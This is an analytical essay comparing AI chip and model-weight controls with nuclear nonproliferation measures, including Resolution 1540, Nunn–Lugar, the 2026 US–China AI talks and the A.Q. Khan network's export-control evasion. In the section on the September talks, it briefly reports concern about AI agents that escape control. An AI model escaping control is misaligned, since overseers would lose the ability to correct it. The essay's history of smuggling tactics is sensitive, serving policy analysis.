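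Chips lose their usefulness faster than plutonium does, which partly favours chip controls. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a batch stolen in 1970 would still be dangerous. Smuggled chips fall behind within a few years, which makes it harder for a pariah state to keep up with the leading laboratories. But an old chip can still run any model that fits in its memory, and models of a given size keep getting more capable.

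### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA can set a single threshold quantity for plutonium because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, whereas the threshold for chips depends on what someone wants to do with them.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips or more. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, would need at least 7,000 to train in two months, but only four to run.

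Suppose companies in some country own a million AI chips and the government can account for 99.9 per cent of them. The other 1,000 are far too few for a frontier training run, so the accounting is good enough to rule out frontier training outside the register. But the missing chips would fill 250 four-chip servers, each able to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To rule out even one such server, the government could lose track of no more than three of the million chips.

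Someone with too few chips can also make up for the shortage by training for longer, whereas waiting does not turn three kilograms of plutonium into a bomb. If a training run takes two months on 7,000 accelerators, it would take about 14 months on 1,000, ignoring breakdowns and failed attempts. The model would be well behind the frontier by then, but it could still be good enough for some purposes.

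The speed of detection also matters. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long it would take to turn diverted material into bomb parts. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for material still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Diverted training chips are like the slower cases, because the new owner has to build a cluster and run it for weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to notice. But someone who has four suitable accelerators and a downloaded model may need only an afternoon to get the model running.

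A sensible "significant quantity" for controls on training would therefore be thousands of chips, and the threshold would have to change as chips and training methods improved.

### The case for controlling compute

Hendrycks and colleagues have good reasons to start with chips. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms because they have to be manufactured and shipped, while information spreads easily. Few companies can make chips able to run frontier models, and most AI compute sits in large data centres. Leading AI companies also spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, which suggests that they have found no cheap substitute for it.

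The paper adds that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. It also cites "scaling laws", the regular improvement in performance as developers use more compute, which have held as compute grew by a factor of a thousand trillion.

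The paper concludes from this that export controls on compute would substantially limit what rogue actors can do. That follows for a rogue actor who trains a model, but not for one who downloads or steals it, because a model's capability correlates with the compute its developer used.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher, reject the nuclear model altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only when its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI is too general a technology for such a cartel and that suppliers cannot reliably keep others from getting its inputs. They add that AI's strategic value varies by degree, whereas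 a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

AI's wide range of uses is mainly an objection to denying it to whole countries. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry, so a large country cut off from chips would lose a great deal and resent it. The 2025 paper proposes excluding only terrorists and small pariah states, whose legitimate demand is tiny. The range of uses still makes terrorists harder to recognise, since a front company that orders a few servers looks like thousands of other customers. Horowitz and Kahn also observe that a supply of physics PhDs helps countries build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison is fair for a state with universities, but a terrorist group cannot educate its own specialists, so a model that could stand in for them would be very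 valuable to it.

On excludability, Horowitz and Kahn accept that the chip supply is concentrated today. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China as evidence that the controls are already being evaded. A Chinese chip industry would weaken American control over China, but that control is not the goal of the 2025 paper. Terrorist groups are not going to build a rival to TSMC, but pariah states could try to buy from the new Chinese suppliers, so keeping chips from North Korea would depend even more on Beijing.

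Open models are a more serious problem for the proposal. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most purposes, including crime, there is no longer a small set of companies or machines to control. This weakens controls on terrorists more than controls on pariah states, because a state would still need hardware to use an open model at scale.

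Continuous value matters in competition between states. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a military AI system loses value once a rival has a better one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave its creator a lasting lead. For terrorists, the objection may even be backwards. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears, so the group only needs a model that is good enough. Hacking is closer to the competition between states, because defenders with newer models can find and repair the flaws that an older model would exploit.

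Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies suit companies and governments that want others to buy and trust their AI products. Regulators could require developers to screen users or test a model before publishing it, but they have no power over a group that already has the model's weights.

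## Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits

The NPT does little about thieves and smugglers, so governments later added a binding UN resolution (Resolution 1540), American funding to secure the former Soviet arsenal (Nunn–Lugar), and the Nuclear Security Summits, where leaders promised to guard nuclear material or get rid of it. All three rely on denying access, as do the 2025 paper's proposals for AI.

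### A duty on every country

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, soon after the exposure of the A.Q. Khan network made the matter urgent. The resolution concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles or other unmanned systems that could deliver them. It defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. This definition includes terrorists, smugglers and companies that trade illegally, but not the North Korean government, so the resolution covers only some of the 2025 paper's "rogue actors".

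Under the resolution, states must not support any non-state actor that tries to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against these activities, and against attempting, assisting or financing them. They must also control "related materials", meaning materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make the weapons and that are covered by the relevant treaties and export arrangements or by national control lists. Governments must account for and guard these items, police their own borders, and license exports and goods in transit. The measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but each government decides what that involves.

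A treaty normally binds a country only after that country ratifies it. The Security Council avoided this step by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace, and by wording the resolution's main paragraphs as decisions. Article 25 of the Charter commits all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The duties therefore applied at once to all 191 members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT.

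A committee of the Council's 15 members tracks compliance with the help of a small group of experts. The experts enter each country's laws and other measures in a table with several hundred fields, known as a matrix. The committee also passes requests for help to countries that might meet them, but it does not investigate or punish violations. Each government had six months to report. By April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. By the committee's 2022 review, about 185 of 193 had reported.

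So nearly every country accepts the duty to report. But the figures are a much weaker measure of security, because an entry in the matrix often means only that a country has a law on the subject. Its customs officers may still be unable to recognise a centrifuge part, and its prosecutors may never have used the law.

Some governments complained that the Council was legislating for the world. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540 set general rules with no end date, as the Council had done for terrorist financing in 2001. Before the vote, India warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset the balance between it and the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee nonproliferation, but it voted for the resolution. The sponsors answered that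 international law had a gap and that terrorists might exploit it before countries could negotiate a treaty.

### Paying to secure a former enemy's weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. The soldiers who guarded them and the scientists who designed them would soon go unpaid. US Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget to help secure and destroy the weapons. President Bush signed the law that December. The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, then received about $300 million to $500 million in most years.

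American contractors cut up bombers, filled in or blew up missile silos, and supplied fences, alarms and strengthened railway wagons. By 2013 the Pentagon's scorecard listed more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles, nearly 500 eliminated silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet weapons, gave them all up by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for more than 20 bombs.

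In the Nunn–Lugar totals, a "deactivated" warhead is one that was removed from its missile or bomber. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, without American observers in its plants. Arms treaties already required many of the cuts, so American money mostly made them faster and safer. Guards, locks and inventory records probably did more to keep weapons from terrorists than destroying missiles did, but nobody can count the thefts they prevented.

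Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the agreement on the same terms, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower one preserved some work on nuclear material, but by then Russia was paying for more of its own security and wanted fewer Americans at its sites. Relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea, and in December 2014 Russian officials told the Americans that they would refuse most of the remaining help. The programme had lasted more than twenty years. Some of the destruction it carried out was permanent, but security equipment needs maintenance and trained staff for as long as the material exists.

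### Promises at the summits

In April 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders and officials from 47 countries met in Washington a year later, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

The summits relied on voluntary pledges rather than a treaty. Governments brought their own pledges, known as "house gifts", and groups of countries made joint ones called "gift baskets". Leaders made these promises in front of one another and had to account for them at the next summit two years later. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. By the White House's count, governments made about 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out about three-quarters of them by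 2016.

The White House also reported that countries had removed or disposed of more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for about 150 bombs. Independent estimates put the world's stock at nearly 1,900 tonnes, so this was only about 0.2 per cent of it. The percentage understates the achievement, since much of the removed material came from research reactors with light security. But most of the world's stock belonged to military programmes, which the summits hardly addressed.

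The summits also sped up ratification of a 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original convention mainly required countries to protect material in international transport. The amendment also required them to protect material in domestic use and storage, and to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Resolution 1540 had taken effect at once, but the amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's members and did not enter into force until May 2016.

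Russia, which has the largest stock of weapons material, did not attend the 2016 summit. It objected that the summits gave instructions to bodies such as the IAEA and that the organisers did not treat all countries equally in the preparations. The dispute over Ukraine had also damaged relations more broadly. No further summit followed, so leaders no longer faced a deadline every two years.

### What a resolution on AI might require

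Resolution 1540 already applies to some uses of AI, because its ban on assisting a weapons plot applies whatever tool is used. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology, so if a government put a model that could help design a pathogen on its control list, it would arguably have to secure the model and control its export. In 2016 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2325, which calls on states to consider rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out these duties. But Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it does not apply to an AI attack on a power grid. It also has no provision for tracking chips in general.

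A new resolution on the same pattern could require every state to:

1. refuse support to any non-state actor that seeks to use AI for mass killing or for attacks on critical infrastructure;
2. make it a crime to steal the weights of a listed model, to smuggle listed chips, or knowingly to supply or finance either for such an attack;
3. keep a register of large holdings of AI chips, and make owners report sales, moves and losses;
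4. make anyone who holds the weights of a listed closed model protect them to an agreed standard and report any theft;
5. license exports and transit of listed chips, and make companies that rent out large amounts of compute check their customers;
6. report to a committee within six months, and name an office that other governments can contact.

The hardest part is deciding what to list. When the Security Council wrote Resolution 1540, exporters had spent decades agreeing on lists of nuclear equipment, chemicals, pathogens and missile parts. AI has no such agreed international list. Governments could list chips by performance, although they would have to revise the list often. Models are harder to list. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, while a Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold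 for frontier models ten times higher. Both thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, which only indirectly indicates how dangerous it is. To list models by dangerous capabilities, governments would have to agree on tests and publish the results without showing terrorists which models to seek.

Resolution 1540 requires governments to regulate whoever holds the dangerous items, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The United States has already regulated an AI company this way, ordering Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos and Fable, as Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recount in a Brookings commentary. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A government can therefore control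 privately owned weights, though in this case it acted abruptly and after the model was already on sale.

The case for binding every country is also stronger for chips than for model weights. Only a few countries have companies that train frontier models, so their governments could agree on how to protect weights without the other 180 or so. Chips pass through many more countries, and a smuggler can choose the one with the weakest customs service.

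Any such resolution would need the consent of the United States and China, which both have vetoes, and that looks unlikely for now. At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The old complaint about legislating for the world would probably also return with more force, because the countries with the most advanced AI would be the resolution's main backers and would be asking other countries to police a technology that most of those countries have to import.

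### Who would need help

A Nunn–Lugar programme for AI would help owners who cannot protect their chips or weights. A poor country on a smuggling route might need customs training and access to a database of chip serial numbers. A university might need help securing a specialised biology model that it keeps on an ordinary server. Some countries that host big data centres are rich but have few security specialists, so they would need expertise more than money.

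Under the nuclear programmes, donors often gave a research reactor low-enriched fuel in return for its highly enriched uranium, so the scientists could keep working after the bomb material was gone. Similarly, a laboratory that gave up its copy of a dangerous model could receive supervised access to the model on someone else's computers.

Under Nunn–Lugar, Americans could watch a missile silo explode and satellites could photograph the hole, but an owner who deletes a set of AI model weights cannot prove that no copy remains. Chips are better suited to this kind of programme, because a donor can take them away or destroy them. Public funding is also harder to justify for AI. Nunn–Lugar paid a nearly bankrupt government to look after its own property, whereas the holders of the most dangerous weights are some of the world's most valuable companies, and taxpayers could reasonably ask why those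 companies should not pay. For most of them, a legal duty to meet a security standard makes more sense than a grant.

Helping a rival is harder still. Hatz reports a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety and security technology takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. An AI company that showed a Chinese developer how it protects its weights would also show Chinese intelligence what to attack. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on securing material in the 1990s, until American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended the exchange. The two countries later tried again and opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing in March 2016.

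### Pledges for AI

Government AI summits have already produced pledges. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China signed, expresses particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to invest in protecting their unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal employees. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement warning that AI could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. China attended but did not sign the statement.

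These pledges deal with private ownership by letting the owners make the promises. They are weaker than the best nuclear pledges because it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Inspectors could check Ukraine's claim that its highly enriched uranium was gone, but "investing in security" can mean almost anything. A company could instead promise to move the weights of its most capable models by a given date into facilities that meet SL4, and to let an outside team try to steal them. A government could promise to account for every large cluster on its territory before the next summit. Regular meetings would also suit AI better than a slow treaty amendment, since participants could update their pledges as the models change.

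Published proposals mostly borrow from other parts of the nuclear system. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under it, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict exports of essential inputs such as chips to countries outside the group. These benefits give countries an incentive to join, which Resolution 1540 largely lacks. However, such a club could entrench the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this criticism of these schemes, and others have long made it of the NPT.

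A proposal by the industry analyst Paul Triolo is closer to the purpose of Resolution 1540. He thinks the United States and China could define red lines on several dangers, including model theft and the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase of talks. They want experts from the two governments to exchange tests and safety methods regularly, with neither side making its precautions conditional on the other's. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi, without bargaining, both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

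### The US–China talks of 2026

American officials have repeatedly described terrorists with advanced AI as a danger to both the United States and China, as the 2025 paper assumes rivals will. The clearest example was Bessent's plan in May for a protocol on non-state actors. He also said that keeping America's lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

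On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" through which each government would alert the other to AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes him two weeks later on Beijing's growing awareness of the risks and reports that the September talks covered non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats, as well as AI agents that escape control.

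China's public accounts are vaguer. Its list of results from the September summit, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for AI incidents, but does not mention terrorists or other non-state actors in connection with AI. The preceding item, on illegal drugs, is much more concrete, describing how the two countries' police had worked together on cases involving precursor chemicals and arrested dozens of suspects. In the official report of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for deeper cooperation against drugs and online fraud, but on AI he spoke only of guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control.

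This silence is weak evidence that China dismisses the danger. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese officials evidently recognise the threat in domestic policy, but they have not yet joined the Americans in publicly naming it as a purpose of the talks. The evidence that the two sides discussed it comes mainly from Bessent.

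The incident channel would operate only after something had gone wrong, when a warning might help the other country protect itself or stop it from blaming the wrong government. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks the channel could work without strategic trust because it requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. Such lines have a mixed record. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two governments would use the new channel effectively. The plan also gave no role to companies, though they would often be the first to notice that someone had stolen a model.

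Greer said that the September talks excluded American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this separation because a dispute over chips could easily take over a dialogue on safety. But under the 2025 paper's proposal that each great power keep track of its own chips, China would have to tell the United States something about where its chips are. That information would help the United States enforce the export controls it uses to limit how many chips China has.

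The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not ease this tension. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these restrictions and the main result Bessent claimed for the meeting, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That agreement covers the two governments' own use of AI. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Nunn–Lugar began under easier conditions, because the United States was not trying to deprive Russia of uranium. In 1993 it even agreed to buy 500 tonnes from dismantled Russian weapons, diluted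 for use in power stations.

Open-weight models could be a better subject for the two governments, because each has reason to fear the other's releases. Before the New York talks, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he expected to discuss both open and closed models. After the talks, he said that China had not realised how powerful its open models were. He estimated that they were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, and said they had no guardrails. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on making open models safer but advise against pressing China to restrict them. Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models.

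## The A.Q. Khan network

Resolution 1540 was partly a response to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who spent about twenty years selling uranium-enrichment equipment, and at least one bomb design, to other governments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already had export rules, and some of Khan's suppliers worked in its member countries. His network is the best-known case of smugglers defeating controls like those the 2025 paper proposes for AI chips. The network also left behind computer files of weapon designs, which are the closest nuclear precedent for stolen model weights.

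### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

Khan trained as a metallurgist. From May 1972 to December 1975 he worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for the enrichment consortium Urenco, according to Expatica. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas near the middle has a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many into cascades, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

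Around the end of 1975, Khan left for Pakistan with secret centrifuge blueprints. One politician's recollection suggests that the Dutch may have had a chance to stop him. Ruud Lubbers, then the economics minister and later prime minister, said in a radio interview that he had heard in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets. He said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. A Dutch government inquiry could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, but it thought Pakistan had probably obtained the data through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*.

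In 1983 a Dutch court tried Khan in his absence, convicted him of espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), prosecutors gave up because they could not serve him with a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there.

### How the network bought

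Pakistan urgently wanted a bomb after India's 1974 test, but its industry could not make centrifuges without foreign help. Khan therefore built a purchasing network, mostly of European engineers and businessmen, some of whom had known him in the Netherlands.

One of them was the Dutch trader Henk Slebos, who told a court that Khan had asked him in 1977 to deliver goods for a project in Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that Dutch officials warned Slebos not to export an American oscilloscope without a licence. He expected them to refuse one, so he sent the main unit to the United Arab Emirates for transport to Pakistan. A court sentenced him in 1985, and another Dutch court convicted him of illegal exports about twenty years later.

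Export rules list goods by specification, so the Khan network's buyers looked for parts and machines that fell just outside the lists. They lied about who would use the goods and shipped them through third countries whose officials asked few questions. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, single out Dubai's free trade zone. Most of the items inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

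Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group sometimes made evasion easier. Companies in Turkey and South Africa, both members, could buy from other member countries with hardly any checks on how the goods would be used. Licensing officers in Germany or Switzerland saw a sale to a trusted partner, and nobody in the partner country looked closely at what happened to the goods next.

### Selling to Iran, North Korea and Libya

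In the 1980s Pakistan began to replace its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which was based on a German design and could spin twice as fast. Khan had surplus P-1s and suppliers who wanted more business. Albright and Hinderstein think he sold mainly for money, but also out of pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls.

Khan's first major customer was reportedly Iran, in 1987. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples, which let it skip much difficult research. In 1994 or 1995, Khan had two containers of used centrifuges shipped to Iran from Dubai. The buyers paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, according to Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who made the arrangements. Iran later received drawings of the P-2 centrifuge. It denies having received any weapon designs.

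Far less is known about North Korea. Khan travelled there, North Koreans visited his laboratory, and Khan later confessed to supplying the country. He also offered help to Iraq in 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. Officials in Iraq's bomb programme suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample, and the programme's former leaders told inspectors that none came.

Libya placed the largest order, and after it renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003, it let inspectors trace what it had bought. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) says Khan first made Libya an offer at a meeting in January 1984, three years before the Iranian deal. Libya left this meeting out of its first account, and inspectors learned of these early contacts only in 2007, from members of the network. The Libyan official who heard the offer declined because he thought the technology was too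 demanding for his country. Libya bought some drawings and parts in 1991, but a UN embargo interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment remained in storage in Dubai.

Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more. After receiving two sample P-2s in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 and then raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of this size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs a year. Each P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the network needed about a million parts, which it had made outside Pakistan. The IAEA lists 13 countries from which companies or people supplied or shipped goods.

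How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed. Khan confessed in 2004 that he had acted alone, but later said he had followed orders. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, conclude that he acted outside government authority in Iran and Libya and went beyond what the government had approved in North Korea. If they are right, a government kept control of its weapons while one of its most trusted officials sold the means to make more, a danger that Lieber and Press had set aside when they argued that states would not give bombs to terrorists.

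### The Malaysian workshop and the BBC China

Some of the million parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a workshop near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an unusually detailed account of it. Tahir offered SCOPE a contract worth about 13 million ringgit for what he said were oil and gas components, and installed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as its technical consultant. The workshop bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The grades it bought were not on any control list, so the purchase needed no licence. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments of finished parts to a trading company in Dubai.

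Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also deleted the drawings from the company's computer and removed its hard disk when he left in October 2003.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. Malaysia had a reason to prefer that conclusion, since the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). But when the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, even they could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

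American and British intelligence knew what the parts were for, and on 4 October 2003 they had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers bound for Libya. The police inventory totals 25,442 parts, about 2.5 per cent of what Libya needed, including 2,208 casings. P-2 parts had been reaching Libya in quantity since December 2002.

Even this search missed centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which sailed on to Libya aboard the same ship. By Tahir's account, he sent Libya electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later without difficulty.

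The seizure mattered less for cutting off supplies than for giving Washington and London direct evidence of a programme that Libya had concealed. Libya renounced the programme eleven weeks later, partly because of the seizure and partly because it wanted relief from sanctions. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, called intelligence "the key that opened the door", a phrase that the CIA's *Cooperation in Libya WMD* quotes with approval. The CIA is not a neutral judge of its own work, but licensing officers had no comparable success to claim.

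Part of the intelligence came from inside the network. In June 2003 Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company. Albright and Hinderstein credit the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort begun in 2003 in which countries cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The initiative has no budget or organisation of its own, and Albright and Hinderstein cite the missed Turkish parts as a sign of how heavily it depends on good intelligence.

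### Light punishments

American agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. Pakistan denied his activities when American officials raised them, and the Americans could not or would not show enough evidence to change its position until after the seizure. Early in 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Musharraf that Washington was about to go public, and Pakistan detained Khan. He confessed in February, and Musharraf pardoned him. Khan then spent several years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person.

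Albright and Rietz estimate that more than 50 people had important roles. Few went to prison for long.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Head of the network | Pardon and house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Khan's main associate, in Dubai | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Gotthard Lerch | Supplier of gas-handling systems for Libya | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
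| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Lerch's partners in South Africa | Sentences of up to 18 years, reduced in practice to five, mostly of house arrest |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Manufacturing and supply | 50 and 41 months, already served while awaiting trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Supplier since the 1970s | Two years, suspended |

The false paperwork protected people in court as well as at customs. The Arms Control Association reports that German authorities could not show that Lerch had knowingly worked for Libya's weapons programme. The Tinners admitted that they knew, but only in a 2012 plea bargain. The Swiss judges found that the family had received 25.6 million francs, mostly from Tahir, but called the penalties the lowest possible. Albright and Rietz list people who escaped prosecution, which makes it hard to believe their view that the verdict sends a strong message of deterrence.

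### The files

Libya also bought a bomb design from the network, and later handed the documents to inspectors in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The documents described a Chinese warhead tested in 1966 and, according to Albright and Hinderstein, included 95 to 97 per cent of the drawings. Inspectors could seal the papers and move them abroad, but could do much less about the copies on computers.

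In 2004 Swiss investigators seized encrypted files from the Tinners. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the files contained weapon designs smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya. Warheads of this kind would have fitted on Iranian and North Korean missiles. Pakistani officials were shocked to learn of the files, because they realised the designs must have come from their own arsenal. The Tinners had apparently not told the CIA about the files, although they had handed over centrifuge parts. The CIA could count those parts, but it had no way of knowing which files the family had kept.

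A senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the designs. According to the IAEA's 2008 report on Libya, much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, "enabling easier use and dissemination". Investigators worked for years but never established who else had received copies.

In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy all the evidence they had seized from the Tinners, about 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. Its stated purpose was to keep the weapon plans out of the wrong hands. A parliamentary oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, later judged the order disproportionate. Its report *Affaire Tinner* (2009) points out that the justice ministry had known about the plans for sixteen months without a serious security alert, and that the government had never considered an American proposal to place them with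 a recognised nuclear power while Swiss prosecutors kept access.

The order also failed because Swiss officials had overlooked some copies and had already shared others with foreign governments, advisers and the IAEA. Prosecutors used these copies to rebuild their case. After the verdicts, Switzerland had the remaining copies destroyed under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment documents that went to the IAEA, Swissinfo reports. This removed the copies that officials knew about, but Albright and Rietz still suspected in 2012 that the Tinners had others.

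### What Libya could not learn from drawings

Engineers often know things they do not write down, such as how a well-balanced rotor sounds or how much to tighten a fitting. People usually learn this tacit knowledge by practising beside someone who has it.

Libya had very little technical expertise. A foreign expert helped its technicians with centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not get one to work in that time. They received 20 assembled machines in 1997 but did not successfully test a single centrifuge until October 2000. By April 2002 they had begun three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, and finished none. They never fed uranium into any of them. Libya said that it did nothing with the bomb design, and the IAEA found that the country could not have designed or made the bomb's components.

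The network knew about this weakness and sold services to address it. It offered continuing technical help, trained Libyans in centrifuge work and twice sent technicians to Spain to learn to run a lathe. The police report also describes a project to equip a workshop in Libya that would make parts the country could not buy. Albright and Hinderstein think that with this support Libya could have finished the plant and been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade. Nobody can test that estimate, but it may be optimistic given Libya's record with 20 finished machines.

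Iran bought many of the same designs and built a large enrichment industry. It had more engineers and worked at it for longer. So how much the designs helped a government depended heavily on how capable it already was.

### Can supply controls work at all?

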